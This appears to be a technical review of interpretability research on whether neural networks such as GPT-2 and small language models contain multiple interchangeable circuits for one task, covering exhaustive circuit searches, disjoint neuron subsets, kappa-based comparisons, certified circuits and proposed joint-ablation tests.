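In a small enough network, researchers can test every possible circuit instead of relying on a search. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) does this with multilayer perceptrons that compute logic functions. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

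In one of two searches for explanations, they ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted and called it perfect if it always gave the network's answer. They then interpreted each neuron in a perfect circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. An interpretation was valid if each gate's output always matched the value assigned to its neuron's activation. The network had 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all.

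In the other, they began with an algorithm and looked for neurons that held its intermediate values. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 matches that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had only one interpreted circuit. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

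The researchers tested the candidates exhaustively, so an unstable search cannot explain these results. But the counts don't show how many mechanisms a network has. A circuit had to be perfect but did not have to be minimal, so adding an idle neuron to a perfect circuit produces another one. XOR also has only four distinct inputs apart from noise, which makes it easy for a circuit to match the network. When the same network had to learn up to four logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell significantly. Language models learn many tasks, so the growth in explanations with network size may not carry over to them.

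### Disjoint groups of neurons that change an answer

In language models, Yavuz limited the test to 12 neurons per question so that all 4,096 (2¹²) subsets could be measured. In the two-step question about *The Lion King*, a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar, who killed his father. For each subset, Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with those from a question about the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and counted the answer as flipped if "Simba" then outscored "Scar".

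| Model | Questions tested | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Flipped by each of two disjoint subsets | Size of the smallest flipping subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 | 1 to 6 neurons |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 | 1 to 8 neurons |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 | 1 to 7 neurons |

Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer.

Finding two disjoint subsets that each flip the answer when changed is evidence against redundancy. If either subset could produce the right answer by itself, changing one would leave the other to produce it. Here, changing either one was enough to lose the right answer.

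A single pool of neurons explains the result better. The effects of individual neurons were nearly additive, and a scaled sum of them accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets in a typical question. Suppose each of the 12 neurons shifts the margin by 0.8. If the intact margin is 3, any four neurons are enough to flip the answer, so the pool can be divided into three disjoint sets that each flip it. If the margin is 6, flipping the answer takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must overlap.

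This example implies that disjoint subsets should be more common when the model is less confident, as Yavuz found. They existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, compared with 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. The finding is exploratory because Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the Qwen results. The low-margin questions may also differ from the others in other ways. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets from the margin alone, without checking what the model then wrote.

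### Two IOI circuits that barely overlap

Chen, Jin and colleagues found their two IOI circuits with a search that learns which connections to keep. After the first run, they added a penalty for choosing the same connections again. GPT-2 has about 32,500 connections, so two random sets the size of these circuits would share about 46. The circuits shared twice as many, which is still very few.

Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that several working circuits for one task are not backups, because they are already present and active in the intact model. But their own removal test is evidence against two independent mechanisms. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance for a choice between two names, even though the rest of the model still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. A second working mechanism should have kept accuracy high, unless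 it needs the 96 shared connections or the ablation disrupted it. Removing only the 1,062 connections unique to the first circuit would help distinguish these explanations.

A circuit can also succeed in isolation by a method that the intact model does not use. Chen, Jin and colleagues intersected 20 IOI circuits and pruned the result to three connections, which chose the right name 86.7% of the time. The connections run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to L10H7, and from L10H7 to the output. L10H7 is a negative name mover, so in the intact model it lowers the right name's score. In isolation, the head receives no information about where to attend, so it probably spreads its attention evenly and lowers the score of every name in the prompt. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the score for "John" would fall further and the circuit would choose "Mary", the right name.

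In the full model, removing any one of the same three connections left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Such a large positive interaction is usually a sign of redundancy, but these connections lie on one chain and can't replace each other along it. At 31% accuracy, the model usually preferred the wrong name, which suggests that the ablation gave later layers misleading input as well as removing information.

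How many different circuits a search can find depends on the criterion they must meet. Using a different search method, Chen, Jin and colleagues compared circuits that had to match all of the model's output probabilities with circuits that only had to pick the right name. The lowest overlap between two runs was 0.34 under the strict criterion and 0.06 under the loose one. We would expect this if many units contribute to the answer and many subsets of them are enough to put the right name first.

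### Interchangeable circuits or unrelated ones

Two papers disagree about whether structurally different circuits do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that they do, based on experiments in which Pythia models continued a repeated sequence of words and the researchers varied how common the words were. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), which concludes that such circuits do different things, kept the model and task fixed and varied the analyst's choices to test whether two competent analysts would describe a model in the same way in documentation for the EU's AI Act.

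| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models, 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters | GPT-2 small |
| Task | Copying a sequence, with a smaller test on subject-verb agreement | IOI |
| What varied | The words in the prompts | Search method, replacement value, altered inputs, measure, size threshold, prompt wording and random seed |
| Circuits compared | 75 for copying | 3,218 different circuits from 7,561 combinations of choices |
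| Overlap | 0.37 to 0.76 on average between word groups, depending on the model | Median of 0.04 |
| Accuracy of the circuits | At least 80% of the model's, except in the smallest model | 51% to 95%, depending on circuit size |
| Test of interchangeability | Whether connections found with some words help with others | Whether two circuits are right on the same sentences |

The best evidence that circuits are interchangeable is that their connections work outside the condition that produced them. Bayat Makou and colleagues began with the connections found for every word group and added those found for only one group. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that group's words and by 73.3 points on the other groups' words. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions did almost as well as the full circuits.

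A positive control used small transformers trained to copy an answer from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. Ablation confirmed that the two rules depended on different components. In the same tests, connections specific to one rule then gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models.

Swapping activations gave weaker evidence. Bayat Makou and colleagues moved the residual stream at the last token from a prompt with common words to one with rare words, or the reverse. In the four larger models, the answer followed the swap at least 94% of the time. But they report this for the layer where the swap worked best, usually near the end of the model. By then the stream probably already contains the answer, so two different mechanisms that write their answers in the same way would produce the same result.

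Mahale's case rests on Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two circuits for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of sentences, but their kappa was 0.015. A kappa of 1 means that two circuits are right and wrong on exactly the same sentences, and 0 means that they agree as often as expected by chance, given their accuracies.

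Mahale's choice of circuits to compare explains part of the conflict. A third of the 7,561 results were circuits of ten connections, which were right only about 51% of the time. Two circuits that are both close to guessing will have a kappa near zero, but neither is a working mechanism for IOI. Differences in size also limit overlap. A circuit of ten connections and one of 10,000 cannot overlap by more than 0.001, and about 18% of the pairs had these sizes.

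This does not explain everything, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even among the larger, more accurate circuits. But for accurate circuits, kappa mostly measures whether their few errors fall on the same sentences. The circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues compared might also have low kappa. In the four larger models, they averaged 88% to 96% accuracy. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time, with unrelated errors, agree on 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%, of examples. At 96%, they agree on 92%. Bayat Makou and colleagues report agreement of 78% to 93%.

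Kappa measures whether two circuits make the same mistakes, and a low value is compatible with a single mechanism. If twelve units contribute to an answer and two circuits contain different subsets of them, each circuit may fail on the sentences where its missing units matter most. Transfer tests whether the circuits can do the same job. To find out whether the results conflict, researchers would have to apply both tests to both sets of circuits, using only accurate circuits of equal size.

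Mahale is still right on the practical point that an analyst could describe a single mechanism in contradictory ways by choosing different settings. The behaviour appeared mainly in early layers in 48% of the results and mainly in late layers in 44%. Even among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs gave conflicting locations. Bayat Makou and colleagues cannot rule out this effect of settings, because they changed the inputs but kept the main search settings the same for each model.

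### What a stability guarantee covers

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy for unstable searches. Its method runs an existing search on many random subsamples of the example questions and records how often each unit or connection appears. It keeps those that appear in nearly all runs and rejects those that appear in almost none. It makes no decision about the rest, but leaves them out of the circuit.

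The guarantee concerns changes to the examples. Suppose the method drops each example with a probability of 60% and keeps a unit only if it appears in more than 95% of runs. Changing one example can affect a run only if the run includes that example, which happens 40% of the time. The unit's rate can therefore fall by at most 40 points, so it stays above 55%, and most runs would still include the unit. In general, if p is the probability of dropping an example and τ is the required rate, the guarantee covers up to

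r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p)

added, removed or replaced examples, rounded down. Here r is 1. With p = 0.9, it would be 5. Anani and colleagues estimate the rates from 1,000 runs, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit was right on every test sentence with 13% of the model's connections, while the ordinary search needed 30%.

The guarantee holds for one search method with fixed settings, so it would not settle most of the disagreements Mahale found. A stable circuit also doesn't have to be the only one. If a model has two equally good chains and the search alternates between them, each appears in about half the runs and the certified circuit leaves out both. If the search always breaks the tie in the same way, the method certifies one chain and rejects the other, although the model could use either.

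### Joint ablations and swaps that would separate the cases

Removing whole circuits is a poor test, because it also removes whatever they share. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that removing any one of their copying circuits reduced accuracy to below 1%, but each circuit included the shared core. They acknowledge that only targeted ablation of multiple circuits could show that a model has several mechanisms. A better test is to divide two circuits into a shared part and two unshared parts, then ablate the unshared parts separately and together.

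| Test | Two mechanisms | One mechanism, different subsets | Unstable search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the unshared part of one circuit | Little or no loss | Some loss | No loss |
| Remove both unshared parts | Far more than the sum of the separate losses | About the sum of the separate losses | No loss |
| Exchange half of one unshared part for half of the other, and run the resulting circuit alone | Usually fails | Usually works | Works |

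The exchange tests whether the units depend on particular partners. In the example with two chains, a circuit made of A1 and B2 fails because B2 receives nothing from B1. In the pool of twelve, units 1, 2, 5 and 6 work as well as units 1 to 4. The result is harder to interpret if B2 can also read A1's output, or if the units in a pool need specific connections, so the exchange should supplement the joint ablation.

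Ablating both unshared parts together could also cause a large loss by disrupting the model, as may have happened in the three-connection circuit. To check, the experimenter can replace both parts' values with those from a sentence that has a different right answer. If these parts carry the answer, the model should switch to the other sentence's answer, whereas disruption alone should not make that answer more likely.

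The joint ablation also needs a positive control. The two-rule transformers are not quite suitable, because each cue requires only one of the rules. A better control would be a small model that has learned two routes to the same answer. Ablation would first need to confirm that the model can still answer when either route is removed, but not when both are.
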